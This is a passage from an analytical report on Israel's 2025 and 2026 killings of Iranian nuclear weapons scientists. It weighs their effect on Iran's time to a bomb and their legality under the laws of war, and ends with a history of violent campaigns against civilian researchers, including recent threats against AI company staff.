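All eleven had worked at or with SPND, and six had been senior managers there. The Institute traced nine of them to the Amad Plan, the weapons program Iran closed in 2003. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank citing Western government sources, some were still working on weaponization when they died. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told PBS Frontline that the dead were university lecturers and that losing them had "zero impact". Ten of the eleven held university posts, but that was normal for Iran's weapons scientists and doesn't contradict the evidence of their ties to SPND.

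Several of the men had more than one specialty.

| Field | Scientists among the eleven |
|---|---|
| Explosives | 6 |
| Neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction | 4 |
| Measuring the results of component tests | 4 |
| Computer simulation relevant to weapons | At least 3 |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 |
| Buying equipment abroad | 2 |
| Reactors for submarines | 2 |
| Theory of centrifuges | 2 |

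Most of these skills are used to build a weapon rather than to enrich uranium. Iran already had the enriched uranium, so the work of the people Israel chose could have determined when Iran built its first bomb. The covert campaign of 2010 to 2012 had removed similar experts when getting that uranium was still Iran's main obstacle.

The attack probably did the most damage where it killed several people who shared a rare skill. FDD's government sources counted Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Amir Hossein Feghhi among Iran's few experts in calculating the force of a nuclear explosion. All three taught at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran and had published with Majid Shahriari, whom assassins killed in 2010. After Shahriari's death, the three could carry on and check one another's work until Israel killed them in June 2025.

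The eleven were 60 years old on average. Anyone who had held a senior post in the Amad Plan would have been at least in his fifties by then, so Israel was killing the generation that had worked in an organized weapons program. Its members would have started to retire within a few years anyway, and many had moved into management. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, for example, had run the Amad Plan's test measurements but had been president of the Islamic Azad University system since 2018. Younger staff presumably did more of the daily engineering. Iran could probably replace a manager like Tehranchi sooner than it could replace the only people who remembered why an earlier design had failed, and outsiders don't know how many of the eleven had knowledge that no one else did.

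### Relatives and neighbors

Israel struck the scientists in their apartments. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat confirmed 71 civilian deaths in five of the strikes, according to L'Orient Today. One strike on a residential complex killed a two-month-old baby and nine other civilians. The strike that killed Saber also killed 15 of his relatives.

Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist, lived three floors below Tehranchi. He told PBS Frontline that the attack killed his daughter, his son-in-law and his grandson. The family knew Tehranchi as a physicist and university head and were unaware that Israel considered him important. The Israeli commander said his forces had done everything possible to limit such deaths.

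### Simultaneous killings, public threats and burned files

Between 2010 and 2012, Iran had months after each attack to promote a deputy and assign more bodyguards. In 2025 it lost nine senior people within hours. In Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, a senior Israeli official said the attacks were timed so that no scientist could be warned by another's death. The timing also meant that people who might have replaced one another died together.

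Israel had never admitted to the earlier killings. This time its military published the names, and Zarka said Israel had killed the men for their part in making a nuclear weapon. Admitting it made Israel's threats to other scientists more believable. During the war, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards and safety to informants. David Albright, the former UN inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, said in its *X space on Iran December 2025* (2025) that Israel had also threatened to kill such scientists' families.

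Israel also attacked the program's records. When officials closed the Amad Plan in 2003, Tehranchi and a colleague urged everyone to write down what they had done. Israeli agents stole one set of these files in 2018. In June 2025 Israel destroyed another copy, apparently in the basement of SPND's headquarters, and bombed two universities with ties to the program. Losing people and files at the same time should set the program back more than losing either alone. It is not known whether Iran has other copies.

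### How Iran hid and replaced its scientists

A senior Iranian official told the Telegraph that by August 2025 Iran had moved most of the surviving scientists and their families to safe houses in Tehran or villas on the northern coast. Several security agencies replaced the single Revolutionary Guards unit that had protected them. Officials asked the scientists whether they still trusted their bodyguards, and replaced the guards of those who did not. Iran also hanged Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist it accused of helping Israel find his colleagues.

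Israeli experts told the newspaper that a new generation had already taken over the dead men's jobs. One Iranian official claimed that hundreds of scientists could replace them, but the president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, said the gap would take time to fill. Iran also seems to have had people left, since Israel killed eleven of the 100 scientists it had listed as the most prominent.

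However, the surviving scientists will probably train fewer successors while they are hidden in villas under guard. People with no connection to the nuclear program now teach the classes they used to give.

The threats did not stop everyone. Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research, survived a strike in June 2025 that killed his wife, and still held the post nine months later. In December 2025 Albright reported some rebuilding at bombed weaponization sites and activity at other SPND sites. But outsiders cannot see when people turn down secret jobs out of fear, and those already in the program may not be free to resign.

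### The killings of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and SPND chairman Jabal Amelian. Airstrikes killed Fouladvand and members of his family in the western city of Borujerd on 28 March, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026).

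Israel was also killing people well below that rank. In *Before winding down the war*, Salem and Shalev describe the funeral in late March of Mohammad Reza Kia, a young nuclear scientist. Almost nothing is publicly known about him except that he had been a doctoral student in nuclear engineering and had his name on a few papers. An Israeli security source told them that the targets included scientists, libraries, archives, laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them". Salem and Shalev give no total for the scientists killed.

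Israel and the United States also bombed scientists' workplaces. The Jerusalem Post reports heavy damage to Malek Ashtar University in Tehran, where two of the eleven men killed in 2025 had taught, citing satellite images analyzed by the Institute for Science and International Security. Strikes also hit Imam Hussein University and a partly underground site where, according to the Israeli military, scientists were developing weapon components. Vilches Arguello reports in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* that between nine and twelve sites linked to weapons work had been hit by May.

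Iran seems to have tried the same tactic. An Israeli court has convicted four people over an Iranian plot to kill an Israeli nuclear scientist, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian assassination plot on Israeli nuclear scientist ends in convictions*.

### Estimates of the time to a bomb

Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could make enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in three to six months. After the June war, their estimate was nine months to a year. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that this estimate had not changed, even after two more months of war.

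These figures describe how long Iran would need once its leaders gave the order, so they do not shrink as time passes without one. They imply that the June attacks added between three and nine months. A preliminary American report, leaked days after the strikes, had put the setback at less than six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Zarka claimed a setback of "quite a number of years".

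Outside experts also disagree. Nicole Grajewski, an Iran specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev in April 2026 that Iran could manage a rapid weapons effort in one to two years if the war stopped. In its report that May, the Institute for Science and International Security judged success unlikely even over that period. The physicist James Acton thought Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year, perhaps substantially less, according to Ynetnews' August article *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*.

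| Date | Source | Time Iran would need |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence | 3 to 6 months |
| After June 2025 | US intelligence | 9 months to a year |
| April 2026 | Grajewski | 1 to 2 years |
| May 2026 | US intelligence | 9 months to a year |
| May 2026 | Institute for Science and International Security | Unlikely to succeed even in 1 to 2 years |
| August 2026 | Acton | Less than a year |

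Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bomb. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains that American analysts tend to estimate how long Iran would need to build a weapon it could deliver, whereas Israeli analysts estimate how long it would need to build a crude device. Grajewski had in mind a simple gun-type bomb, the design used at Hiroshima. Such a bomb would depend much less than a missile warhead on the explosives expertise of the men killed in 2025, so their deaths would delay it less.

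### Why the estimates cannot isolate the deaths

None of these figures separates the effect of losing people from the effect of everything else that happened in the same weeks. In June 2025 Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also destroyed the plant at Isfahan that turned uranium gas into the metal a bomb needs. A satellite study by the Institute for Science and International Security also found damage at a centrifuge factory, a reactor and SPND's headquarters. But the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent seem to have survived, much of it probably in tunnels at Isfahan. If enriched further, this uranium would be enough for about ten bombs.

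The killings matter most if the bombing of the enrichment plants did little to slow Iran's production of weapons-grade uranium. Suppose Iran needs a year to dig out its uranium, build new centrifuges and replace the metal plant. New weapon designers could learn during that year, and the deaths would cause no delay unless replacing the dead took longer. But Iran may have centrifuges in storage that inspectors never counted. The Arms Control Association estimates that with about 100 advanced machines and access to its stockpile, Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within weeks. Designing and building the weapon would then be the slowest step, so time spent replacing the dead would be more likely to delay the bomb.

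The American estimate did not change in 2026, which is weak evidence that the later killings achieved little. Analysts may have thought Amelian, Fouladvand and the others were replaceable, but it is equally possible that producing fuel still set the pace, in which case further damage to weapon design would not change the estimate. The Reuters sources attributed the unchanged estimate partly to the choice of targets, since the United States had concentrated on conventional forces. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the estimate is wrong because it does not fit the visible destruction at the weaponization sites, but this argument also combines the effects of losing buildings, equipment and people.

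Iran may not have been building a bomb. Albright said Israeli officials had told him before the June war that Iran had not decided to build one and was working to shorten the time it would need. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told PBS Frontline that his agency had no credible information that Iran was developing a weapon. If Iran had not decided to build a bomb, the attacks only lengthened the time it would need if it later chose to, rather than delaying a planned completion date.

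### Whether know-how can be destroyed

Albright makes the strongest case that the deaths matter. He accepts that nobody can bomb knowledge, but told Reuters that know-how "certainly can be destroyed". The weaponization program was small and very secretive, so a few people probably carried much of its latest work in their heads, including how the parts were meant to fit together. Iran also lost managers experienced in running such a project. Albright thinks the killings have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. An estimate of the delay in months would not include this effect, since a program could finish on time and still produce a bomb that fails.

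CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* broadly agrees that losing skilled people can do as much harm as losing facilities. It rightly lists centrifuge operation and uranium processing among the skills that are hard to replace, but few of the eleven men had worked in either field.

Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on nonproliferation, expected Iran to recover. He told the Associated Press that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would eventually get the job done. The documents would still be around, he said, and the next generation of doctoral students could work out the rest. He may have been too confident about the documents, given the attack on the archive. Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based analyst of nuclear forces, thought the uranium was the key element and that the rest was reasonably well known. He suspected that the killings were partly meant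 to scare people away, and asked whether Israel would go on to kill physics students. Nine months later an attack killed Kia, who had been a doctoral student until 2017.

Iran had prepared for such losses by spreading the work across many institutions. In April 2025 Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, the former head of the atomic energy organization, said that nuclear knowledge was distributed across the country's universities and research institutes. Israel killed him two months later. Training many nuclear physicists protects a country against losing a few, but most of them have never worked on a weapon. Abbasi-Davani's argument therefore applies better to enrichment, which employed thousands of people, than to the work of the three experts at Shahid Beheshti.

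Iran could also seek help abroad. Al Majalla reports that scientists connected to SPND made at least two secret visits to Russian military research institutions in 2024, looking for technology that would help them check a weapon design without a nuclear test. At least three of the eleven earned their doctorates in Russia. Foreign experts could shorten the time Iran needs to train replacements, though any government that sent them would risk being caught helping Iran build a bomb.

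Expertise might also leave Iran. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* warns that war could scatter the country's nuclear and missile specialists, and that some might work for other countries or armed groups if Iran's atomic energy organization collapsed. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) raises the same possibility. Western governments had this fear about Soviet scientists in the 1990s and paid them to stay at home, but such payments would be much harder to arrange in a country those governments were bombing.

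The attacks have given Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. Saber's brother called for Iran to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons, and said Iran could have had a bomb within two years if it had wanted one. Sources told a Washington Post reporter that if the regime survived the 2026 war, it might rush to build a bomb as a deterrent. Iraq reacted that way to the bombing of Osirak in 1981. So far, though, Iran has shown little sign of rushing. Satellite images published by August 2026 showed no resumed enrichment and no attempt to retrieve the uranium, perhaps because Israel and the United States were watching and would probably have struck again.

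### What inspectors could see by November 2026

In its latest report, from 13 November 2026, the IAEA said its inspectors had not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025 and could not confirm where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent were. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. If the plant is intact, Iran may need its weapon designers sooner than the damage to its other sites suggests.

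Iran says talks on inspections cannot go ahead while the American president threatens further attacks. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors return (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and insisted that the UN nuclear agency keep what it learns confidential (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Abbasi-Davani had made a similar complaint to the agency in 2011.

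## Whether weapons scientists are lawful targets

Israel never offered a legal defense of the killings in Iran between 2007 and 2020, because it never admitted to them. In June 2025, it gave a legal defense of its new attacks in a letter to the UN Security Council, saying it was attacking "key individuals involved in Iran's efforts to achieve nuclear weapons", along with military sites, to remove an imminent threat.

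One body of law governs whether a state may use force against another. A separate one, the law of armed conflict, governs whom and what it may attack once fighting begins, and it binds both sides equally whoever started the war, as Just Security's *Expert Q&A* explains. Killing a scientist can therefore be unlawful even when the state had a lawful basis for going to war.

### Peacetime killings and the claim of self-defense

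In peacetime, the law almost never permits assassination. Sending agents to kill someone abroad violates the other country's sovereignty. Human rights law also forbids arbitrary killing, which in practice means that a state may use lethal force only against an immediate threat to life, and a scientist driving home does not pose one. *Is Killing Iran's Nuclear Scientists a War Crime?* (Pomerantz, 2020) reports that both the European Union and former CIA head John Brennan called the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh a "criminal act".

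A government can claim self-defense, which Article 51 of the UN Charter allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act shortly before an attack, but only if the attack is imminent, force is necessary because nothing milder would work, and the response is proportionate to the threat. The traditional test of imminence comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under that test, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment of deliberation".

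A weapons program rarely meets that test, since even a hurried one takes months. Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at Sheffield, favors a looser test in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). He argues that a state facing nuclear attack may use its last opportunity to prevent it, because self-defense after a nuclear strike may be impossible. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) takes the stricter view that Iran's threats and possible future weapons were not an armed attack, so the strikes were illegal. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic thought the operation almost certainly illegal, according to Just Security. Even the looser test is hard to apply to Iran, because American intelligence did not believe Iran was actively pursuing a bomb, and it is difficult to say when the last opportunity to stop an attack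 will pass if nobody has decided to build the weapon.

Israel also claims that it did not need to meet the test. Its official legal account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Operation "Rising Lion"*, treats the June war as part of an armed conflict that had gone on for years. The American law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie agree in CERL's *Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear weapons program is fully justified*, and date the conflict to April 2024 at the latest, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Marten Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, is doubtful in Articles of War's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025), because the two countries had not exchanged fire for more than six months before the June war. The argument would be weaker still for the covert killings, which took place before either country had openly attacked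 the other's territory.

Nine of the scientists died in the opening strikes, so it matters whether the law of armed conflict covers the first attack of a war. Some scholars think the first attack triggers that law but is not governed by it. Tsagourias and Zwanenburg both think the law applies to the first attack too.

### The Red Cross test

In war, a state may attack members of the enemy's armed forces at any time, whatever their job, unless they have surrendered or are captured or wounded. It may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. This rule on civilians appears in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Israel, Iran and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but most lawyers think the rule binds them anyway as customary law.

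No treaty defines what it means to take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) consulted experts over five years, but they could not agree, so it published its own interpretation in 2009. Under this guidance, an act must meet three conditions to count as direct participation. It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy property that the law protects (threshold of harm). The harm must result directly from the act, or from a particular military operation of which the act is an integral part (direct causation). The act must also be designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other (belligerent nexus).

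A civilian designing a nuclear weapon for a country at war probably meets two of the conditions. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar who took part in the ICRC's meetings, argues in *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025) that the likely harm is great enough, because merely possessing such a weapon would force the enemy to change its military plans. The work is also linked to the conflict if its purpose is to produce a weapon for use against that enemy. Schmitt thinks this is true even of a designer whose government forced him to take part, but not of someone who doesn't know what his work is for.

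The requirement of direct causation makes it difficult to treat weapons scientists as lawful targets. The ICRC requires the harm to follow in a single causal step, and it lists scientific research and weapons design as indirect participation in hostilities. After the designer finishes, other people must still build the bomb, order its use and deliver it. On this reading, a scientist's participation does not become direct because the program could not do without him. Ammunition workers may be indispensable to an army and still keep their protection from attack. One of several lookouts at an ambush loses that protection even if the ambush would have succeeded without him.

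An officer in a military research unit is a lawful target without meeting any of these conditions, because he belongs to the armed forces. This is true even if his only work is measuring detonators. Civilian employees of a defense ministry, however, remain civilians unless the state has incorporated them into its forces, either formally or by giving them a continuing combat role.

A university professor whose published research happens to help a weapons program fails the test for another reason, because he did not design the work to harm an enemy. One of the men who died in June 2025 was an antenna specialist whose research had many military uses, but the Institute for Science and International Security found no evidence that he had worked for SPND or the Amad Plan. The usefulness of his research would not by itself have made him a lawful target. But a professor who also designs warheads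 for the state is in the same position as any other civilian designer.

| Person | ICRC's reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian weapons designer | Protected | Possible target if the work is critical to the weapon |
| Uniformed officer in a research unit | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Professor doing general research | Protected | Protected |
| Professor who also designs weapons | Protected | Same as a civilian designer |

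### Scholars on the June 2025 killings

Israel has used both possible justifications. Its foreign ministry describes some of the dead as military scientists, whom it could attack because of their status. It describes the nuclear scientists at SPND as direct participants who were using "exceptional, necessary expertise" to achieve a pivotal effect on the conflict. Israel's *Operation "Rising Lion" and the Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025) notes that SPND answers to Iran's defense ministry, but this link would not by itself make SPND's staff soldiers. *Brazen Attack on International Law*, from Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counts scientists and lecturers among the civilians it accuses Israel of deliberately attacking.

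The Israeli wording resembles a footnote in the ICRC's guidance. According to the footnote, the experts generally regarded civilian weapons scientists as protected, but some had doubts about extreme cases in which one person's expertise might decide a war, such as the nuclear experts of the Second World War. At one of the meetings, several experts insisted that there had been a consensus since that war that nuclear weapons experts were not direct participants, however valuable their work (ICRC 2006). One accepted the principle but doubted that it could hold in such extreme cases. Schmitt recalls that this doubt had a fair amount of support.

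Based on the public evidence, Schmitt leans toward thinking the June attacks were lawful, but he says he lacks the facts to be sure. He would ask how advanced the program was, what each person did and how critical that work was. Tsagourias goes further, arguing that nuclear scientists actively developing a weapon contribute directly because their expertise is hard to replace.

Zwanenburg thinks the killings were apparently unlawful, since the scientists seem to have been civilians who were not taking a direct part in hostilities. He also doubts that any one scientist today matters as much as Oppenheimer did. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025), by Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann, calls any deliberate attack on these scientists a war crime. They accept that Fakhrizadeh had done his research as a member of the armed forces or a similar body, but found no confirmation that the men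 killed in 2025 had. If they are right, Fakhrizadeh, who was killed outside open war, had the weakest claim to civilian status. Laurie Blank, an American specialist in humanitarian law, told the Associated Press that outsiders could not reach a definite conclusion without Israel's intelligence, according to Arab News.

The case for attacking civilian designers thus depends partly on whether a program can replace them. Israel's ambassador said the dead scientists "basically had everything in their mind", while some analysts expected their deputies to take over. If the deputies can do the work, the exception for uniquely valuable experts does not apply. The exception also requires that the expertise could decide the conflict. American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb, much longer than the twelve-day June war. Israel's argument is therefore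 much stronger if that war was part of a longer conflict.

A better argument for the broader reading is consistency. Many experts with military backgrounds thought an army could lawfully attack a person who assembles roadside bombs in a basement, even when he is away from it. One asked why the law should protect a state's arms workers better than an insurgent's bomb maker. Schmitt replies that a roadside bomb is usually close to being used, whereas a factory shell may never reach the battlefield. An unfinished nuclear weapon is more like the shell in this respect, although it could do far more damage.

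The American military lawyer Hays Parks, whom Schmitt quotes, suggested in 1989, as a rule of thumb, that a civilian might be a lawful target if his government exempted him from military service because he was worth more in his civilian job. A leading weapons scientist might be exempted for that reason. Under the same rule, many of the civilians at Los Alamos and Livermore might have been lawful targets. An expert at the 2006 meeting argued that if weapons scientists were taking part in hostilities, states would have to put them in the armed forces or leave them without the protection from prosecution that soldiers have.

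### Scientists at home with their families

Even if a scientist is a lawful target, the people around him usually are not. An attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare them, and must call off the attack if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no acceptable ratio of harm to advantage. Lawyers judge an attack by the harm and advantage its planners could reasonably have expected, not by how it turned out.

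Investigators confirmed 71 civilian deaths in five of the June strikes on scientists' apartments, or about 14 per strike. The military advantage of such a strike comes almost entirely from killing one person, because the strike destroys no centrifuges. If a deputy could replace the scientist within weeks, the advantage is small and even a few civilian deaths may be excessive. The advantage is larger if the scientist was one of three people who could calculate the force of an explosion. In either case, possibly delaying a bomb that Iran may not have decided to build is a less concrete advantage than destroying a missile that is ready to fire.

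The Israeli foreign ministry says Israel's precautions included attacking weapons factories at night, when fewer civilians would be nearby. But apartment buildings usually have more people in them at night, and the opening strikes came in the early hours of 13 June. Israel also gave warnings where it thought circumstances allowed, but warning a scientist's neighbors would probably have warned him too. The strike that killed Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber's son came while Saber was away, which raises the question of what the planners had done to check that Saber was there.

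Lawyers who regard the scientists as protected civilians consider these attacks unlawful regardless of the harm to neighbors. They hold that a state may bomb a weapons laboratory while scientists are inside, provided the expected civilian deaths are not excessive, but may not target the scientists at home. One expert said in 2006 that even if arms workers did take a direct part in hostilities, an enemy could attack them only while they were at work. Schmitt instead follows the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which people who repeatedly take part in hostilities do not regain protection between shifts.

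The British raid on the staff housing at Peenemünde is a precedent for attacking weapons scientists where they sleep, but it predates the 1977 protocol by more than thirty years. Israel also threatened scientists' relatives, according to David Albright, and no reading of the present law would allow an attack aimed at them.

### Responsibility, prevention and precedent

The moral case for killing a weapons scientist begins with his choice to work on weapons. Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the Iranian scientists were legitimate targets because they were helping a government that called for Israel's elimination acquire the means to carry it out. But a weapons designer has not attacked anyone, and political leaders will decide whether to finish the weapon and use it. He may also have had little choice. Iran has imprisoned and intimidated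 some of its own scientists, and a man who works under threat bears less moral responsibility, even if the law treats him the same as a volunteer.

The preventive argument depends less on guilt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear attack would kill 500,000 people and that killing several scientists lowers the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point. That saves 500 lives on average, far more than the 71 civilians known to have died in those five strikes. But if the killings make the scientists' government more determined to get a bomb and raise the chance of an attack by the same amount, 500 more people die on average. A delay also prevents an attack only if the attack would have come during the delay or something else stops the program in the meantime. Nobody can measure changes in probability this small, so a frightened enough government can use the calculation to justify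 almost anything. Tobey expects states to override legal and ethical objections when they believe their existence is at stake.

An opinion article in Physics World warns that treating scientists as combatants because of their expertise will endanger scientists everywhere. Israel's ambassador denied that Israel had done this, and said the scientists died for building a weapon rather than for knowing physics. A rule limited to weapons designers would leave most physicists safe if governments applied it honestly. But the evidence that a physicist designs weapons rather than just teaching is usually secret, and the government that wants to kill him judges it itself. Other governments can claim the same right, including Iran's, which has apparently plotted to kill an Israeli nuclear scientist.

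## Violent campaigns against civilian researchers

Since the 1970s, individuals and small groups without state backing have also tried to stop technologies by bombing, shooting and threatening civilian researchers. These attackers usually oppose a whole field, such as computing, animal research or artificial intelligence (AI), which is harder to stop than a single program because it has many employers and sources of money. They also know much less about their victims' work than Israel knew about the work of Iran's weapons scientists.

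### Kaczynski's bombs, 1978 to 1995

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor at Berkeley who lived alone in a Montana cabin, sent or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. He wanted a revolution to bring down the industrial system, which he believed was destroying nature and human freedom.

The three people Ted Kaczynski killed were a computer store owner, an advertising executive and a timber industry lobbyist who opened a package meant for his predecessor. None was a researcher. Most of the researchers he injured went back to work. In June 1993, two bombs maimed the geneticist Charles Epstein and the computer scientist David Gelernter within three days. Epstein became president of the American Society of Human Genetics three years later, and Gelernter went on teaching at Yale. John Hauser, a Berkeley graduate student and air force pilot,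 lost several fingers to a bomb in 1985, which ended his hope of becoming an astronaut. He later became an engineering professor.

Genetics and computing grew rapidly during and after the bombings. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and finished in 2003, two years ahead of schedule. But one man's 16 bombs in 17 years could hardly have slowed fields that employed hundreds of thousands of people, so his failure is only weak evidence about what a larger campaign might do.

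Kaczynski won one concession when the Washington Post printed his 35,000-word manifesto in September 1995, after he promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. His brother recognized its ideas and style, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He died in prison in 2023.

### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. In 1997 a television documentary showed its staff hitting dogs, and customers began to leave. In 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the company. Some supporters held lawful protests, while others damaged property, sent threats and falsely accused employees of abusing children. In February 2001 masked men beat the managing director outside his home, but he recovered and stayed in his job.

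The campaign did more damage by frightening Huntingdon's business partners. The Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew a loan of about £22 million in early 2001, and an American investment firm took over the debt. Stockbrokers stopped trading the shares, which fell to a few pence. By the middle of that year no commercial bank would serve the company, so the Bank of England gave it an account. The government later provided insurance because the company's insurance broker had pulled out. Huntingdon moved its legal headquarters to the United States. In 2005, the New York Stock Exchange postponed the company's listing on the morning trading was due to start.

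The company survived, and SHAC gave up in 2014. In 2015 the company merged with a competitor and took the name Envigo, and in 2019 a larger company, Covance, bought its testing business.

Both countries passed laws aimed at the campaign's methods. A British act of 2005 made it a crime to threaten or harm a company's business partners in order to hurt an animal research organization. In 2006 the US Congress extended a law on attacks against animal enterprises to cover people and firms connected with them. That year a jury convicted SHAC's American branch and six activists, who received sentences of one to six years. British police arrested 32 people in a single operation in 2007, and in 2009 a court sentenced seven to between four and eleven years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail.

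The number of animal experiments in Britain was slightly lower in 2001 than in 1999, but by 2013 it was more than 50% above the 1999 level, according to the Home Office, which licenses the experiments.

| Year | Procedures on animals in Great Britain | Events in the Huntingdon campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2.66 million | SHAC begins |
| 2001 | 2.62 million | Assault on the managing director; banks withdraw |
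| 2005 | 2.90 million | New British law |
| 2007 | 3.20 million | Mass arrests |
| 2009 | 3.62 million | Leaders go to prison |
| 2013 | 4.12 million | Last full year of the campaign |

These totals overstate how much testing grew. The Home Office counts breeding a genetically modified animal as a procedure, and most of the increase came from this breeding, mainly of mice. The number of other procedures changed little. So the campaign did not reduce animal research in Britain, though there might have been slightly more of it without the campaign. The total later fell, to about 2.7 million in 2023, but nearly all of that drop came after SHAC closed.

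### Attacks on University of California researchers

Activists in California focused on individual scientists. Dario Ringach, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studied vision in monkeys. Protesters came to his home repeatedly. In June 2006 somebody tried to firebomb one of his colleagues but left the device at a neighbor's house, where it failed to go off. That August Ringach wrote to the activists that they had won and asked them to leave his family alone. He stopped his experiments on monkeys but kept his post, and later defended animal research in public.

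Another UCLA neuroscientist, David Jentsch, however, continued his research on monkeys after activists burned his car in March 2009. He also helped organize a rally for animal research, which drew several hundred people to the campus the next month. In August 2008, a firebomb in Santa Cruz forced a biologist to flee his house with his wife and small children, and another destroyed a colleague's car. The biologist also continued his work.

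California passed a law in 2008 against publishing researchers' personal details to incite violence, and UCLA obtained court orders to keep activists away from its staff. Prosecutors charged four people over protests at researchers' homes, but a judge dismissed the case in 2010 because the indictment was too vague. Nobody has gone to prison for the Santa Cruz firebombs.

According to US Department of Agriculture figures, the number of monkeys and other primates used in American laboratories rose by about a quarter, from about 57,000 in 2000 to 71,000 in 2010. Over the same period, the total for all species the department counts, which exclude most rats and mice, fell from about 1.3 million to 1.1 million. Activists attacked primate research hardest, so it should have shrunk most if fear had driven the overall decline.

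### Nanotechnology and nuclear power, 2010 to 2012

Attackers in Mexico and Europe began targeting newer technologies. In April 2010 Swiss police stopped three people who were carrying explosives and had planned to attack a nanotechnology center that IBM was building near Zurich. The center opened in May 2011, and two months later a court sentenced each of them to more than three years in prison.

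In Mexico, a group that admired Kaczynski and feared that nanotechnology would destroy life on Earth began sending bombs to universities in 2011. That August, one bomb injured two professors at a campus near Mexico City, but both survived. Neither was an obvious target for opponents of nanotechnology, since one managed a technology transfer center and the other specialized in robotics. The group later said it had also murdered a biotechnologist that year, though police had blamed robbers. Mexican universities continued their nanotechnology research, and the group went on to claim attacks on people with no connection to science.

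In May 2012 two Italian anarchists shot the chief executive of Ansaldo Nucleare, a nuclear engineering company, in the leg. He recovered, and a court sentenced the men to roughly nine and eleven years in prison. Italy had already abandoned its plans for new nuclear power stations because voters rejected them in a referendum in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident.

### Threats and attacks against AI company staff

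On 21 November 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their office. WIRED reported that the company had received information about a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. An internal message said he had expressed interest in physically harming staff. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers told police he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices. No attack followed. The man disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

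A more serious incident occurred on 10 April 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, traveled from Texas to kill the head of an AI company, threw a Molotov cocktail at his home and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. News reports identify the target as Sam Altman of OpenAI. Officers found a document on Moreno-Gama that called for killing AI executives and investors. It also discussed the danger that AI would cause human extinction, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

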